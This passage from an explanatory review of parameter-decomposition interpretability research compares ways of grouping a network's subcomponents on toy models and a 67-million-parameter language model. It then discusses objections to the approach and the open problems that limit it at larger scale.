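Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity would do best on the toy networks, which makes the result more credible. K-FAC's average score was low, but its scores differed greatly between methods, and it scored 0.80 on the five adversarial decompositions. It was also a good measure of whether two subcomponents belonged together, but using it did not always produce correct groups.

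On the planted benchmark the order reversed, and Fisher similarity did better than co-activation. Mayner does not count this in Fisher similarity's favor, because co-activation there carried no information about the right groups. The result does show that co-activation can fail completely when importances do not reflect the structure being sought.

The third comparison used the 67-million-parameter language model, where nobody knows the right groups. Mayner divided its subcomponents into 1,024 groups and measured how much the model's predictions degraded when only some of the groups were active. Co-activation did better than a control that ignored the direction of the gradients, and the control did better than K-FAC, Fisher similarity and a third gradient-based measure.

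The co-activation groups also had a much larger effect on individual behaviours than the K-FAC groups. For example, on the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups chosen by co-activation lowered the log-probability of the next word, "her", by 14.2, compared with 1.8 for K-FAC. Activating only the chosen groups restored nearly all of the prediction with co-activation and almost none with K-FAC. But the co-activation groups also disturbed unrelated predictions more. Larger or more general groups could produce the same pattern, so these figures are not clear evidence of better separated circuits.

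The training objective may also favour co-activation. Stochastic and adversarial decomposition both learn importances that should be high only where the network needs a subcomponent. In the toy networks each mechanism serves one input feature, so its subcomponents should become important together whenever that feature appears. Comparing importances should then reveal the groups almost directly. Mayner took the correct groups from the parameters rather than the importances, so the test is not circular, but it suits co-activation well. The language-model test likewise gives better scores to groups that preserve predictions when others are absent, which is close to what the decomposition was trained to do.

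Two mechanisms that usually occur together, like the digits and patterns in the previous section's mixed images, would be harder to separate because co-activation could easily merge them. In one of Mayner's artificial tests, where different triggers had the same effect on the output, co-activation's lead over Fisher similarity fell from 0.48 to 0.22 as the triggers became correlated.

### Objections to parameter decomposition

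A large network may have no true set of mechanisms to find. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that looking for one presupposes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. They themselves assume only that a network does not use all its machinery equally on every input. The stable number of subcomponents supports this assumption, because a method that imposed arbitrary divisions could have kept making more of them. But many subcomponents in real models probably matter to some degree on most inputs, and the researchers suggest replacing the nearly binary importances with a scale that allows shorter or more detailed descriptions.

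Requiring the components to sum to the weights is also an assumption. Their effects on the output need not add, because each ablation runs the complete nonlinear network and so includes the cross terms. Olah, Turner and Conerly raised a harder problem, which is that a shared weight may not be the sum of the values its circuits need. A decomposition could treat the shared weight as one component that both circuits use, much as the stochastic method treated the identity matrix. That would describe the weights accurately but would not separate the circuits.

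In reply to a related criticism, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that parameter decomposition assumes less than a transcoder because it stays within the original architecture, while a transcoder can learn computations that the network could not perform. This is an advantage, but it does not settle how circuits share weights.

Rank-one subcomponents solved the worst memory problem, but finding harmful removals still requires many extra runs of the network. One proposed way to reduce this computation is to decompose a model only for one kind of input, such as computer code. This would miss mechanisms that the network never uses on those inputs, but it might be enough for a narrow investigation.

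The results also depend less on guesswork than in the first version, where the experimenter had to know roughly how many components each input needed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that in an idealised case without noise, even a tiny penalty on importances should select the right decomposition. But real training is noisy, and the adversarial method has five loss terms to balance. The researchers also did not very carefully tune the setting that controls group size.

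Finding the parts of a network does not explain how they interact. The traced circuits show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but they don't contain enough information to compute the model's output. They measure influence with gradients, which can underestimate a connection when attention is already almost entirely on one token. A preliminary analysis of the MLPs suggests that subcomponents interact more simply than they could have. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that the training encourages simpler interactions, because it is hard to make many parts removable if they all depend on one another.

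The largest model decomposed in full so far has 67 million parameters, and the researchers examined only a few of its behaviours. They think better searches for harmful removals and better predictions of importance would help decompose larger models. Nobody has yet shown that a model with billions of parameters would split into a manageable number of subcomponents, or that these would be as easy to interpret.
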